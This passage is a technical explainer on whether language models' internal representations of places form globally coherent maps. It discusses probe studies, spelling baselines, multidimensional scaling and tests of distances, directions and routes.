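# Whether language models' geographic representations form globally coherent maps

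## What has been found about places inside language models?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it on books, web pages and other writing, which mention many places. Since 2023, researchers have examined the numbers that such models compute while processing a place's name. These numbers contain considerable information about its location, and a simple formula can often use them to estimate a city's latitude and longitude to within a few hundred kilometres.

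Even if a language model locates thousands of places individually, those locations may not form a coherent map. On a map, the distances are consistent with one another and with the directions, and a road that leaves one town arrives at another. Researchers disagree about whether models' geographic knowledge is coherent in this way, which is a separate question from how accurate it is.

### Reading a location out of a model

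Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No step requires the model to give coordinates, but training can reward geographic knowledge indirectly, because a passage about a drive north from Lyon is easier to continue if something in the model reflects where Lyon is.

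A language model processes text through a series of stages called layers before making a prediction. Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable settings that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and researchers treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The numbers aren't labeled, so researchers can't simply look up the one that represents latitude.

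A linear probe is a way round this. It is a formula of the following kind, which a researcher fits after the model's training is over:

predicted latitude = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*a*₄₀₉₆

The *a*'s are the numbers in the activation, and the *w*'s are weights chosen to make the predictions match the true latitudes of a set of known places. Fitting the weights does not change the language model. Because a formula with thousands of weights can memorise the places used to fit it, researchers use ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to discourage large weights. They also score the probe only on held-out places, which were not used in the fitting.

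The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always predicts the average latitude, and negative for one that does worse. An R² of 0.91 means the typical error is about 30 percent of the typical spread in the true values, since the square root of 1 − 0.91 is 0.3.

### Three datasets, from the world to one city

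The experiment in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), first posted in October 2023 by two researchers at MIT, set off most of the later work. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three lists of places with known coordinates. The world list has 39,585 cities, natural features and structures, taken from a database built on Wikipedia and limited to places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. It leans towards the English-speaking world and heavily over-represents British railway stations. The United States list has 29,997 entries from the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., including counties, postal codes and colleges. The New York City list has 19,838 schools, places of worship, stations, bridges and other sites that the city government tracks.

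About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reworded these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not be reading the activation of the word "Iowa". For New York, they put all the buildings of one complex, such as an airport, together in either the training set or the test set.

Gurnee and Tegmark then ran each name through Llama-2 models and the smaller Pythia models, and recorded the activation at the name's last token. These models process text from left to right, so the whole name is first available at that token. The researchers fitted a ridge-regression probe at each layer. The table gives R² on held-out places for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, using activations from 60 percent of the way through the layers.

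| Dataset | Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The scores did not drop much when other text preceded the name. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried nonlinear probes, small neural networks that can detect much more complex patterns than a weighted sum can, but these improved the scores little. If the coordinates had been encoded only nonlinearly, these probes should have done much better. Most of the location information that either kind of probe could find therefore lies along straight directions in the activation space.

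R² measures error relative to the spread of the places being predicted. For New York, an R² of 0.36 means that the typical error is 80 percent of what one would get by putting every site at the city's average position, even though errors there amount to kilometres, compared with hundreds of kilometres on the world list. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, independently reran the world experiment on Llama-2-7B and obtained an R² of 0.87. On the roughly 6,000 held-out places that he examined most closely, half of the predictions fell within about 760 km of the true location.

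Researchers still use probes to study models newer than Llama-2. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nonlinear probes for latitude and longitude at five layers of several such models. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered a rough geographic ordering without training a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, they took the vectors that commercial services return for a piece of text, subtracted those of one group of example places from those of another, and ranked other places along the resulting axis.

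### How much of the score is geography

The spelling of a place name reveals a good deal about its location. A reader who has never heard of a town ending in "-ovo" can guess that it is in eastern Europe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how informative such cues are by predicting the same coordinates without a language model, using only the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. The predictions reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York.

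The Llama-2 probes score well above the first two spelling baselines, recovering between 63 and 77 percent of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained. In New York, however, the smaller model's score of 0.22 is below the spelling baseline, and the larger model's 0.36 is within that baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many New York entries contain a borough name or a number, which is enough to account for these scores. The results therefore do not support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models might be forming a map at city level.

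The world score can also be high without accurate placement inside countries. Because countries are small compared with the planet, a predictor that puts every place at its country's average position reaches an R² of 0.96 in Barenholtz's calculation. That is higher than any Llama-2 model managed, even though the predictor would put Marseille and Lille on the same spot. Within countries, the Llama-2-7B probe ordered places only weakly, with a correlation between predicted and true position of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Most of the high score comes from getting the country right, and Barenholtz argues that associations between words could account for much of that without any map.

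### Leaving out whole regions

When a researcher holds out places at random, almost every test place has neighbours among the places used to fit the probe. The probe may then have learned only that activations that mark a place as French belong near 47° north and 2° east, that Japanese ones belong near 36° north and 138° east, and so on for each country. Its predictions would look like a world map, but the arrangement of the countries would come from the coordinates the researcher supplied.

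Gurnee and Tegmark saw this problem and refitted their probes with whole blocks left out, one country at a time for the world and one state at a time for the United States. They concluded that the probe's directions carried over to the relative position of the missing country, but that the probe had memorised absolute positions. That is, a missing country tended to be placed on the correct side of the others, but not in its proper location. For New York, where the blocks were boroughs, the predictions were barely better than chance.

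Barenholtz made the test harder by removing one continent at a time. For Llama-2-7B, the pooled R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so the predictions were worse than using the average position for every place. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error for American places was over 150 degrees. A probe fitted without the Americas has almost no data from that far west, and a linear fit is poorly constrained outside the range of its data. A model could therefore arrange the continents well along a curved surface in its activation space and still fail this test. But the result does remove one easy argument for a world map, that the probe works on places left out of its training data, because it works on those places when the data cover the region around them.

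### Space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also found evidence that depends less on the probe. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units called neurons, and each neuron has weights that determine what it responds to in the activation and what it adds back. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the fitted probe. Some of these "space neurons" track latitude or longitude quite well for cities, natural features and structures alike. The probe cannot have created the signal in these neurons, because they arose from next-token prediction alone, without training on coordinates.

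To find out what such neurons do, Gurnee and Tegmark set individual neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron in layer 20, the ten most affected passages all described a climate, and in most of them the model had to predict the code for a type of tropical climate. For another neuron, the model had to predict the word "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including one about Mount Etna being among the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

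So the model does use these neurons, at least for facts that vary by region. The test did not require it to work out how far apart two places are or which is farther north. Gurnee and Tegmark report that in preliminary trials their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial relations unless they reasoned in several steps, which made it hard to test whether the models use the coordinates to answer such questions.

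### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

Gurnee and Tegmark made more modest claims in the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2024 than in the first version. In the first abstract, they wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the published abstract, they wrote of "more coherent and grounded representations" and of models that possess "basic ingredients of a world model". The phrase "more coherent" is a comparison and doesn't specify how coherent the representations are. They also write that the true extent and structure of the spatial representations remain unclear.

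Critics had objected to the stronger wording at once. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, writing that a correlation between activations and locations was "no substitute for a map". He pointed out that the paper's own picture of the world put a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. His collaborator Ernest Davis proposed a test based on these errors, which was to ask the model how far a misplaced city is from one that the probe places correctly. If the answer does not follow from the misplaced position, the model is not using that map to answer. Davis expected that it would not follow, but he had no data. His test still addressed the right question, which is whether a model's location for a place agrees with the model's answers about how that place relates to others.

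Davis also objected that the recovered longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends meeting, although they meet on the Earth. This is partly because Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probe to longitude as a plain number, so two nearby islands on either side of the 180° meridian count as almost 360 degrees apart, whatever the model contains.

### Located well, or fitting together

R² measures pointwise accuracy, meaning how close each place's predicted location is to its real one. A model's geographic representations are globally coherent if all their distances, directions and connections can be true of a single layout, whether or not that layout is the real one.

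A model's map can be coherent without being accurate, or the reverse. Suppose a model stored a mirror image of the world, with east and west exchanged. Every distance would be right and every triangle would close, so the map would be perfectly coherent. But if the mirror stood at the average longitude, longitudes read directly from the map would score an R² of −3. Each error would be twice the place's distance from that average, so the squared errors would add up to four times the total squared distance from the average, and R² is one minus that ratio.

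A model's answers can also each be roughly accurate without fitting together on any map. Suppose a model gives the distance from Madrid to Paris as 1,000 km, from Paris to Berlin as 800 km and from Madrid to Berlin as 1,900 km. Each answer is within 10% of the true figure (roughly 1,050, 880 and 1,870 km). But the route through Paris would total 1,800 km, and a direct line cannot be longer than a detour, so no map can contain all three distances. Real models show related faults. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters on local districts in Britain. The models were moderately accurate on multiple-choice questions but had low consistency on pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, such as whether one district is east of another and whether it is west of it.

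A coordinate probe cannot detect this sort of inconsistency. It assigns each name one latitude and one longitude, and the distances between any such points obey the rules of geometry, however badly the points are placed. Evidence about coherence has to come from the distances between activations, from the distances and directions in a model's answers, or from the routes it produces, as in the dispute over a model trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan.

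## What must hold for place judgements to form one map?

A coordinate probe's predictions always fit on one map, so even a perfect score cannot show that a model's geography is coherent. Tests of coherence instead check distances, directions and routes, and some of these tests apply only to certain kinds of map.

### A perfect probe with almost no geography

A high probe score implies little about how activations are arranged. Suppose a model's activations have 100 dimensions, and their values vary independently across a large set of places, each with variance σ². Dimension 1 records latitude, dimension 2 records longitude, and the other 98 record things unrelated to location, such as a town's age or the length of its name. A probe for latitude can put all its weight on dimension 1 and predict every latitude exactly, with an R² of 1. A probe for longitude can do the same with dimension 2.

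The squared distance between the activations of two places is a sum of 100 terms:

distance² = (difference in dimension 1)² + (difference in dimension 2)² + … + (difference in dimension 100)²

Each term averages 2σ², so the sum averages 200σ². Latitude and longitude account for 4σ² of that, or 2 percent. The activation nearest to Lyon's would probably belong to a town of similar age with a name of similar length, which could be on any continent. If all 100 dimensions have the same distribution of values, squared distances between activations correlate with squared distances on the map at only √0.02, or about 0.14.

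Trained networks can be similarly lopsided. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to output an easy feature, the value of one entry, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

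The hard feature still controlled its part of the output. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy feature stayed the same. A model may therefore use geography even if geography contributes little to the distances between its activations.

### Metric maps and graph maps

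The conditions a model's judgements must meet depend on the kind of map. A metric map, such as a city plan drawn to scale, fixes the distances and angles between all its places. A graph map, such as a subway diagram, records which places are connected and what move leads from one to the next. Psychologists who study human navigation also describe a mixed form called a labelled graph. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, define it as a network of connections between places that also carries local information about distance.

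Baumann and Mallot (2023) point out in *Metric information in cognitive maps* that a traveller can correct one label in such a graph without changing any other, so the three labels around a triangle may remain inconsistent indefinitely. On a metric map, moving one place changes its distances to the others.

Some correct graph maps cannot be drawn to scale on a flat surface. Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, are evenly spaced on a 40 km ring road around a lake. By road, neighbouring towns are 10 km apart and opposite towns are 20 km apart. On a flat map drawn to scale from these distances, B would have to be exactly halfway between A and C, because it is 10 km from each and they are 20 km apart. D would have to be at the same spot for the same reason, but B and D are 20 km apart.

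| Condition | Metric map | Graph map |
|---|---|---|
| The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A | Must hold | Need not hold (one-way streets) |
| No direct distance is longer than a detour | Must hold | Need not hold for the labels |
| All the distances fit on one plane or globe | Must hold | Need not hold |
| Directions agree with distances everywhere | Must hold | Need not hold beyond single steps |
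| Two routes to the same place end at the same place | Must hold | Must hold |
| A closed loop returns to its start | Must hold | Must hold |

### Distances

Symmetry is the simplest condition on distances, and people's judgements break it. The review *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) describes a study in which students at Arizona State University judged an ordinary campus building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. Tversky expects the asymmetry would vanish if one person had to answer both questions at once, because people know that distances are symmetric and would adjust their answers. For the same reason, researchers should ask a language model the two questions in separate conversations.

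The invented distances between Madrid, Paris and Berlin broke the triangle inequality, which can be written as:

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C)

Distances of 300 km from A to B, 400 km from B to C and 800 km from A to C also cannot fit on one map, because the direct distance from A to C is 100 km longer than the route through B.

The test is easy to pass, however. No triangle can fail if the longest distance in a set is at most twice the shortest, so a model that answered every question with a random number between 500 and 1,000 km would always pass. Straight-line distances between activations also pass, whatever the model has learned, because straight-line distances between any points obey the triangle inequality.

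A much stronger test is whether all the distances fit on one plane. Suppose a model puts four places, A, B, C and D, each 100 km from the other three. Every triangle is equilateral, so all of them satisfy the triangle inequality. But on a flat map, the only point equally far from A, B and C is the centre of their triangle, which is 57.7 km from each. D would have to be above or below the map to be 100 km from all three.

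Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) extends this check to any number of places. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, set out the procedure. The researcher squares all the distances and enters them in a table with one row and one column per place. The next step, called double centring, replaces each squared distance with

−½ × (squared distance − mean of its row − mean of its column + mean of the whole table)

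For the four places, the squared distances are 0 on the diagonal and 10,000 km² elsewhere, and every mean is 7,500. Double centring gives this table:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,750 | −1,250 | −1,250 | −1,250 |
| B | −1,250 | 3,750 | −1,250 | −1,250 |
| C | −1,250 | −1,250 | 3,750 | −1,250 |
| D | −1,250 | −1,250 | −1,250 | 3,750 |

If the distances come from a real layout, each diagonal entry is the squared distance from a place to the centre of the group. Here that distance is √3,750, or about 61 km.

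The researcher then computes the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue belongs to one of a set of perpendicular axes through the layout and equals the sum of the places' squared coordinates along that axis. For these four places, the eigenvalues are 5,000, 5,000, 5,000 and 0. Centring always makes one eigenvalue 0. The other three are equal, so the places spread as far in a third dimension as in the first two, like the corners of a triangular pyramid. The best flat map keeps 10,000 of the total 15,000, or two-thirds.

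The three cases below show how to read the eigenvalues. In each, A, B and C stay 100 km apart while D moves. All three pass every triangle test.

| Distance of D from A, B and C | Eigenvalues (km²) | Where the four places fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 5,000; 5,000; 5,000; 0 | In three dimensions, but not on a plane |
| 57.7 km | 5,000; 5,000; 0; 0 | On a plane |
| 55 km | 5,000; 5,000; 0; −231 | Nowhere |

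A negative eigenvalue would be a sum of squares below zero, which is impossible for real positions. A table of distances can be realised in some flat space exactly when no eigenvalue is negative, and the number of positive eigenvalues is then the number of dimensions needed. The ring-road distances give eigenvalues of 200, 200, 0 and −100, so extra dimensions would not help there either.

The test becomes more demanding as places are added. Two coordinates per place, minus the three numbers that set the position and rotation of the whole map, determine every distance. With four places, five numbers have to account for six distances, and with 100 places, 197 numbers have to account for 4,950 distances.

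MDS returns a layout even when no layout fits the distances. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, usually two, and the procedure discards the rest. A map-like picture is weak evidence of coherence without a measure of what the procedure discarded. One such measure is stress, which grows with the gaps between the distances in the picture and the original ones. *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* (Van der Klis and Tellings, 2020) describes the common practice of adding dimensions one at a time until the stress stops falling by much.

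Shifting, rotating or flipping a layout does not change the distances between its places. Before comparing a layout with a real map, researchers therefore find the shift, rotation and reflection that bring it closest to the map, a step called Procrustes analysis. The comparison then measures the layout's shape but not its orientation, so a mirror image of the world counts as a match.

The planar test works for a region, but even exact distances fail it at the scale of the Earth. Three points spaced evenly around the equator are about 13,300 km from one another and about 10,000 km from the North Pole. On a plane, a place equally far from all three would be 7,700 km from each. For world-scale answers, a researcher can convert each surface distance *s* into the straight line through the Earth, 2*R* sin(*s*/2*R*), where *R* is the Earth's radius and the angle is in radians. The converted distances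 should fit in three dimensions, with every place on the surface of one sphere.

### Distances between activations

Activations are already points in a space, so the question is whether they are arranged like the places they represent. Representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe in *Representational geometry*, can test this without a fitted probe. It applies directly to language models. The researcher records an activation for each place, computes the distance between every pair of activations, and correlates those distances with the distances between the places.

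Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure whether pairs of places that are farther apart in the world also tend to be farther apart in the model. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffle the place names many times and recompute the correlation each time. An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence because it treats the pairs as independent, when each place appears in many of them. For example, 100 places make 4,950 pairs, and each place appears in 99.

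The result depends on how the researcher measures distance. Correlation distance, a popular choice, is 1 minus the correlation between two activations, and it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if three centred activations lie in one plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the distance from the first to the third is 1.5, but the two steps through the second are 0.5 each and total only 1. This violation comes from the formula and isn't evidence about the model.

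Straight-line distances can also mislead if the places lie on a curved surface inside the activation space, because the line between two distant points cuts across the bends. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, note that a linear formula can recover a position from a simple arc. A curve that winds through more dimensions allows linear formulas to compute more complicated functions of that position, so a network may benefit from bending its map.

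Modell and colleagues instead estimated distances along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. They did this with a small GPT-2 model's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. The order along the curve matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99, although the curve was far from straight. A test for places that uses only straight lines could likewise miss a map that is coherent but bent.

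A low similarity score can also come from features unrelated to geography, as in the 100-dimensional example. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on hard features of the same type could look less similar to each other than either did to a network trained only on easy ones. Similarity analysis therefore tests whether geography dominates the arrangement of the activations. It can't rule out a good map in a few low-variance dimensions.

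### Directions

Directions can distinguish a map from its mirror image, which distances cannot. Directions must also satisfy their own consistency rules, though some of the obvious ones apply only to flat maps.

If "north of" means "at a higher latitude than", a model's judgements are inconsistent when they place A north of B, B north of C and C north of A. On a globe, three such judgements using "east of" can all be true if east is measured the shorter way round. Tokyo is 140 degrees of longitude east of London, Los Angeles is 102 degrees east of Tokyo, and London is 118 degrees east of Los Angeles, which adds up to 360 degrees.

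Reversing a direction is also less simple than it looks. On a flat map, the bearing from B to A (the angle clockwise from north) differs from the bearing from A to B by exactly 180 degrees. On a globe, the shortest path between two places at the same northern latitude curves towards the pole, so travellers from either end set off partly northwards. If both places are at latitude φ and their longitudes differ by Δ, the eastbound traveller's initial bearing is given by

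tan(bearing) = 1 ÷ (sin φ × tan(Δ/2))

For two places at 45° N that are 90 degrees of longitude apart, roughly the positions of Eau Claire in Wisconsin and Bordeaux in France, the initial eastbound bearing is 54.7° and the initial westbound bearing is 305.3°. A naive reversal test that adds 180 degrees to the first bearing would give 234.7° for the return, and so count an error of about 71 degrees against two correct answers. The discrepancy shrinks at short range, to less than one degree for places 100 km apart at 45° N.

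Within a region small enough to treat as flat, three judgements of direction can contradict one another even if no distances are given. If B is due north of A and C is due east of B, then C must lie somewhere between north and east of A. If the third judgement puts C in any other direction from A, no map can fit all three.

A wrong judgement of direction can still fit a coherent map. Tversky recounts an experiment in which most people thought that Reno was east of San Diego, although it is to the west. The usual explanation is that they reasoned from the states, since Nevada is generally east of California. Their answer would be true on a map with Nevada shifted east. It becomes incoherent only if the same person also gives answers that require Reno to be farther west.

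### Loops and routes

A loop test combines distances and directions to check whether a route returns to its start. Suppose that, according to a model, B is 300 km due north of A and C is 400 km due east of B. On a flat map, A must then be 500 km from C on a bearing of about 233°. If the model gives the right distance but places A due west of C, the route from A through B and C ends 100 km west and 300 km north of A, a miss of 316 km. The three distances pass the triangle test, so that test would not detect the error.

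Long loops need a correction for the shape of the Earth. A traveller who starts at 45° N and goes north, east, south and then west, 1,000 km each time, finishes about 200 km east of the start. The eastward leg crosses more degrees of longitude than the westward leg because the meridians are closer together farther north.

On a graph map, a loop involves only connections. A taxi that goes around a block must return to the corner it left. Two routes to the same corner must also allow the same next streets, apart from rules that depend on the direction of arrival, such as a ban on U-turns. If a model continues the two routes as if they ended at different corners, its continuations don't describe a single street network, even if each route looks plausible by itself. The formal tests used on the Manhattan taxi models develop this idea and come from automata theory.

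A traveller can take good shortcuts without a metric map, because adding up the labelled steps of a graph also gives a direction. Baumann and Mallot reanalysed an experiment that Warren and colleagues had designed to distinguish metric maps from labelled graphs. Participants walked through a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes", each of which moved them instantly to another part of the maze and turned them by 90 degrees. No flat map can represent such a maze correctly, but only one participant in fifty reported noticing anything odd. When asked to walk straight to hidden objects, participants veered towards the wormholes, and Warren and colleagues concluded that they were using a labelled graph.

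Baumann and Mallot fitted flat maps to the same labels. No flat map could fit them exactly, and the procedure produced two different layouts. They reported results for the one that matched people's headings better, although it fitted the labels less well. This distorted map predicted the headings about as well as the graph did. Its average error was 15 degrees in one experiment and 2 degrees in another, compared with 12 and 6 degrees for the graph, and neither difference was statistically significant. Large and systematic errors are therefore compatible with a single metric map. Distinguishing such a map from a graph requires questions on which the best-fitting map and the graph give clearly different answers.

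### One layout for every kind of question

Even if a model's distances are consistent with each other and so are its directions, the two sets may imply different maps. The strictest test is to ask the model for coordinates, distances and directions in separate conversations, then calculate distances and bearings from the coordinates and compare them with the model's other answers. Davis proposed a version of this test that used a probe's coordinates instead of stated ones, and asked the model about distances involving cities the probe had misplaced.

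Testing whether a model's place judgements form one map requires comparing its own answers with each other. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to lay out the same cities twice, once from distances derived from a language model and once from the true distances. Comparing those layouts measures the model's accuracy. To measure coherence, a researcher would replace the true distances with those implied by the model's coordinates.

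The wording of a question can change the implied map. Bhandari and colleagues gave the larger of their two LLaMA models three worked examples and then asked it for the position of each of 3,527 cities. The average error was 1,069 km when the prompt used the word "geo-coordinates" and 1,634 km when it used "latitude and longitude". The model answered for 99 percent of cities with both wordings, so skipped cities can't explain the gap. Without the examples, the "latitude and longitude" prompt gave an error of only 386 km, but the model answered for just 31 percent of cities. Comparisons between tasks have to use the same places, or they may reflect which questions the model answered.

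The tasks also have to concern the same quantity. Denver and Chicago are about 1,480 km apart in a straight line and about 1,600 km apart by road, and text often gives the road distance or a travel time. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* suggests this as one reason for models' errors on straight-line distances from Los Angeles airport, since the Airbnb descriptions behind that test often give driving distances or times. If every road distance were 1.3 times the straight-line distance, the answers would still fit a map, only at a different scale. But rescaling can't correct for detours around lakes and mountains, because they vary from pair to pair.

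### Random error and incoherence

A model with one coherent map could still fail most of these tests if its answers contained random error. Such error scatters the answers around the distances on a single layout, so averaging many answers to the same question tends to cancel it. Averaging does not remove incoherence, because incoherent answers are not based on a single layout.

How often random errors break the triangle inequality depends heavily on the choice of places. If three places lie almost in a line, with true distances of 500, 500 and 990 km, and each distance is judged with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 percent, the inequality fails about 43 percent of the time. With three places that are all 500 km apart, the same errors practically never cause a failure.

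Dokmanić and colleagues applied classical MDS to the train times between five Swiss cities and obtained a layout that matches the map remarkably well. Five of the ten triangles among the cities break the triangle inequality, by between one and six minutes, though the researchers don't present the example in these terms. For instance, the timetable time from Lausanne to Zürich is 128 minutes, while the two legs through Bern add up to 122. The size of the failures relative to the distances is a better indication of how close the data are to a map than the number of failed triangles, which would make these data look hopeless.

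A noise control shows how much failure to expect from random error alone. The researcher asks each question several times in different wordings to estimate the scatter, and fits one layout to the averaged answers. The researcher then generates many sets of artificial answers from that layout, with random errors of the same size and the same rounding, and runs the same test on them. If the model's answers fail by more than nearly all the artificial sets do, random error is not enough to explain the failure.

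The estimate of scatter should come from repeated questions, not from the gap between the answers and the truth. A model whose map was stretched by 20 percent from east to west would make many large errors, all consistent with one layout. Treating those errors as noise would add too much scatter to the artificial answers, and an incoherent model could then pass as coherent by comparison.

Another control is to shuffle the model's errors, measured relative to the truth, among the pairs of places. If the model's actual answers fit a single layout better than answers rebuilt from the shuffled errors do, its errors are organised as a distorted map's would be.

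Averaging over wordings can also hide a real inconsistency. Tversky describes an experiment in which people in Michigan estimated distances between American cities while imagining themselves on one coast or the other. They exaggerated distances near whichever coast they imagined being on. Averaging the two viewpoints would have hidden that the implied map changed with the question. Researchers therefore need to test each wording separately as well as the average.

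An inconsistency too large to be random error may still not come from the stored map. An answer depends on both what someone remembers and how they process it, and Tversky notes that the two are hard to separate by observing behaviour. For example, a model could hold a coherent map but add distance to its answers whenever a border lies between two places. Those answers might not fit on any plane, even though the stored map does.

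## Do internal representations preserve the distances between places?

A model's answers about places can contradict one another even when its internal map is coherent. Some researchers therefore measure the distances between activations instead of using the answers.

Distances between activations can reveal a failure that a coordinate probe misses. Suppose a model's activations held no information about location except a label for each place's country, and each label had its own direction in the activation space, perpendicular to the others. A probe could still reach the R² of 0.96 that Barenholtz calculated for country averages. But if every label had a length of 1, the activations of a French place would be the same distance, √2, from those of a Spanish place as from those of a Japanese place.

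### Distances between countries

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes by comparing distances inside language models with distances on the Earth. They used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion parameters. For cities in 100 countries, they put each city's name into a prompt that began "The latitude and longitude of" and averaged the activations of all the prompt's tokens. They represented each country by one activation (from layer 16 of DeBERTa-v2 or layer 24 of GPT-Neo) and one position on the globe.

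For each country, Chen and colleagues ranked the other 99 twice, by distance in the model and by distance on the Earth. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Chen and colleagues found an average τ between 0.20 and 0.21 for all three of their measures of distance between activations. For a given country, the nearer of two other countries on Earth was also nearer in the model about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They describe a "high correlation" in their introduction but call the result "not highly robust or conclusive" when they report it. τ was significant for 5 of the 20 countries for which they give significance tests.

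A τ of 0.2 is hard to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues' results imply that a model could have a good map and still score low, and averaging over the whole prompt adds more information unrelated to location. But even this weak agreement may reflect spelling rather than geography. Chen and colleagues kept each city's name in its original spelling and added the name of its district. Neighbouring countries often share a language, so their place names look alike, and the researchers had no spelling baseline.

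More recent evidence suggests that models arrange countries in a reproducible way, though not necessarily by location. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, derives one vector per country from a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model and measures the distances between all 2,775 pairs of countries. The rank correlation between two models' distances was 0.86 for Llama and Qwen and 0.70 for each of the other two pairings. Noise could not produce correlations this high, but models trained on similar text could easily share an arrangement based on religion or wealth, and a shared arrangement may still be inaccurate.

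*Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings* (2026) uses the correlation between distances in a model's internal representations and geographic distances as a measure of success, but the models receive extra training on locations. A high correlation would show that developers can add geographic distances to a model, but not whether ordinary training produces them.

### Keeping neighbours and keeping distances

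Distances between activations could also fail to match distances on Earth because the model's map is stretched unevenly. On a rubber map with England stretched to several times its size and Siberia left as it was, every town would keep its neighbours, but the distances would no longer be in proportion.

Modell and colleagues define a homeomorphism as a one-to-one mapping between places and activations that is continuous in both directions, so nearby places have nearby activations and vice versa. They define an isometry as a homeomorphism that also preserves distances, up to a choice of unit, when measured along the surface on which the activations lie.

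Their main theorem gives a condition for the second property. The researcher first scales all the activations to length 1. The condition is that, for nearby places, the cosine of the angle between two activations depends only on the real distance *d* between the places, through a smooth function *g* of *d*² that decreases from *g*(0) = 1. For two such activations *u* and *v*:

|*u* − *v*|² = 2 − 2 cos(angle) = 2 − 2*g*(*d*²) ≈ −2*g*′(0) × *d*²

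A short distance on the ground is therefore multiplied by √(−2*g*′(0)) in the activation space. Because this factor is the same everywhere, the lengths of whole routes stay in proportion too. The condition would fail if a model trained mostly on English text placed two villages in Kent as far apart in that space as two cities in Siberia.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years, dates and colours, but not on places. GPT-2's curve for the years 1900 to 1999 met the first standard but not the second, because consecutive years were farther apart late in the century than early in it. The researchers then tried a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale, where the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

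A stretched map can still be coherent, just as a stretched time line can. A poor match between activation distances and kilometres therefore does not prove incoherence, because the distances might fit another layout, such as one that gives the most space to the regions people write about most. However, a researcher who tries many layouts could find one that fits by chance. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after seeing the plain one fail, so new data would provide a better test of it.

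With OpenAI's text embeddings for dates and colours, the distances matched only after the researchers had reduced the vectors to the few directions with the most variance. The discarded directions often had clear structure too. If the same is true of vectors for places, raw distances like those Chen and colleagues used reflect geography and much else.

### Fitting a globe to the activations

One way to remove the other information is to look for the part of the activations that best matches a chosen shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) did this for cities in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each of their 2,000 prompts gave the home cities of three people, for example Luke in Boston, William in Toronto and Michael in Cancún, and asked who lives closest to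 Luke. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of Luke's city.

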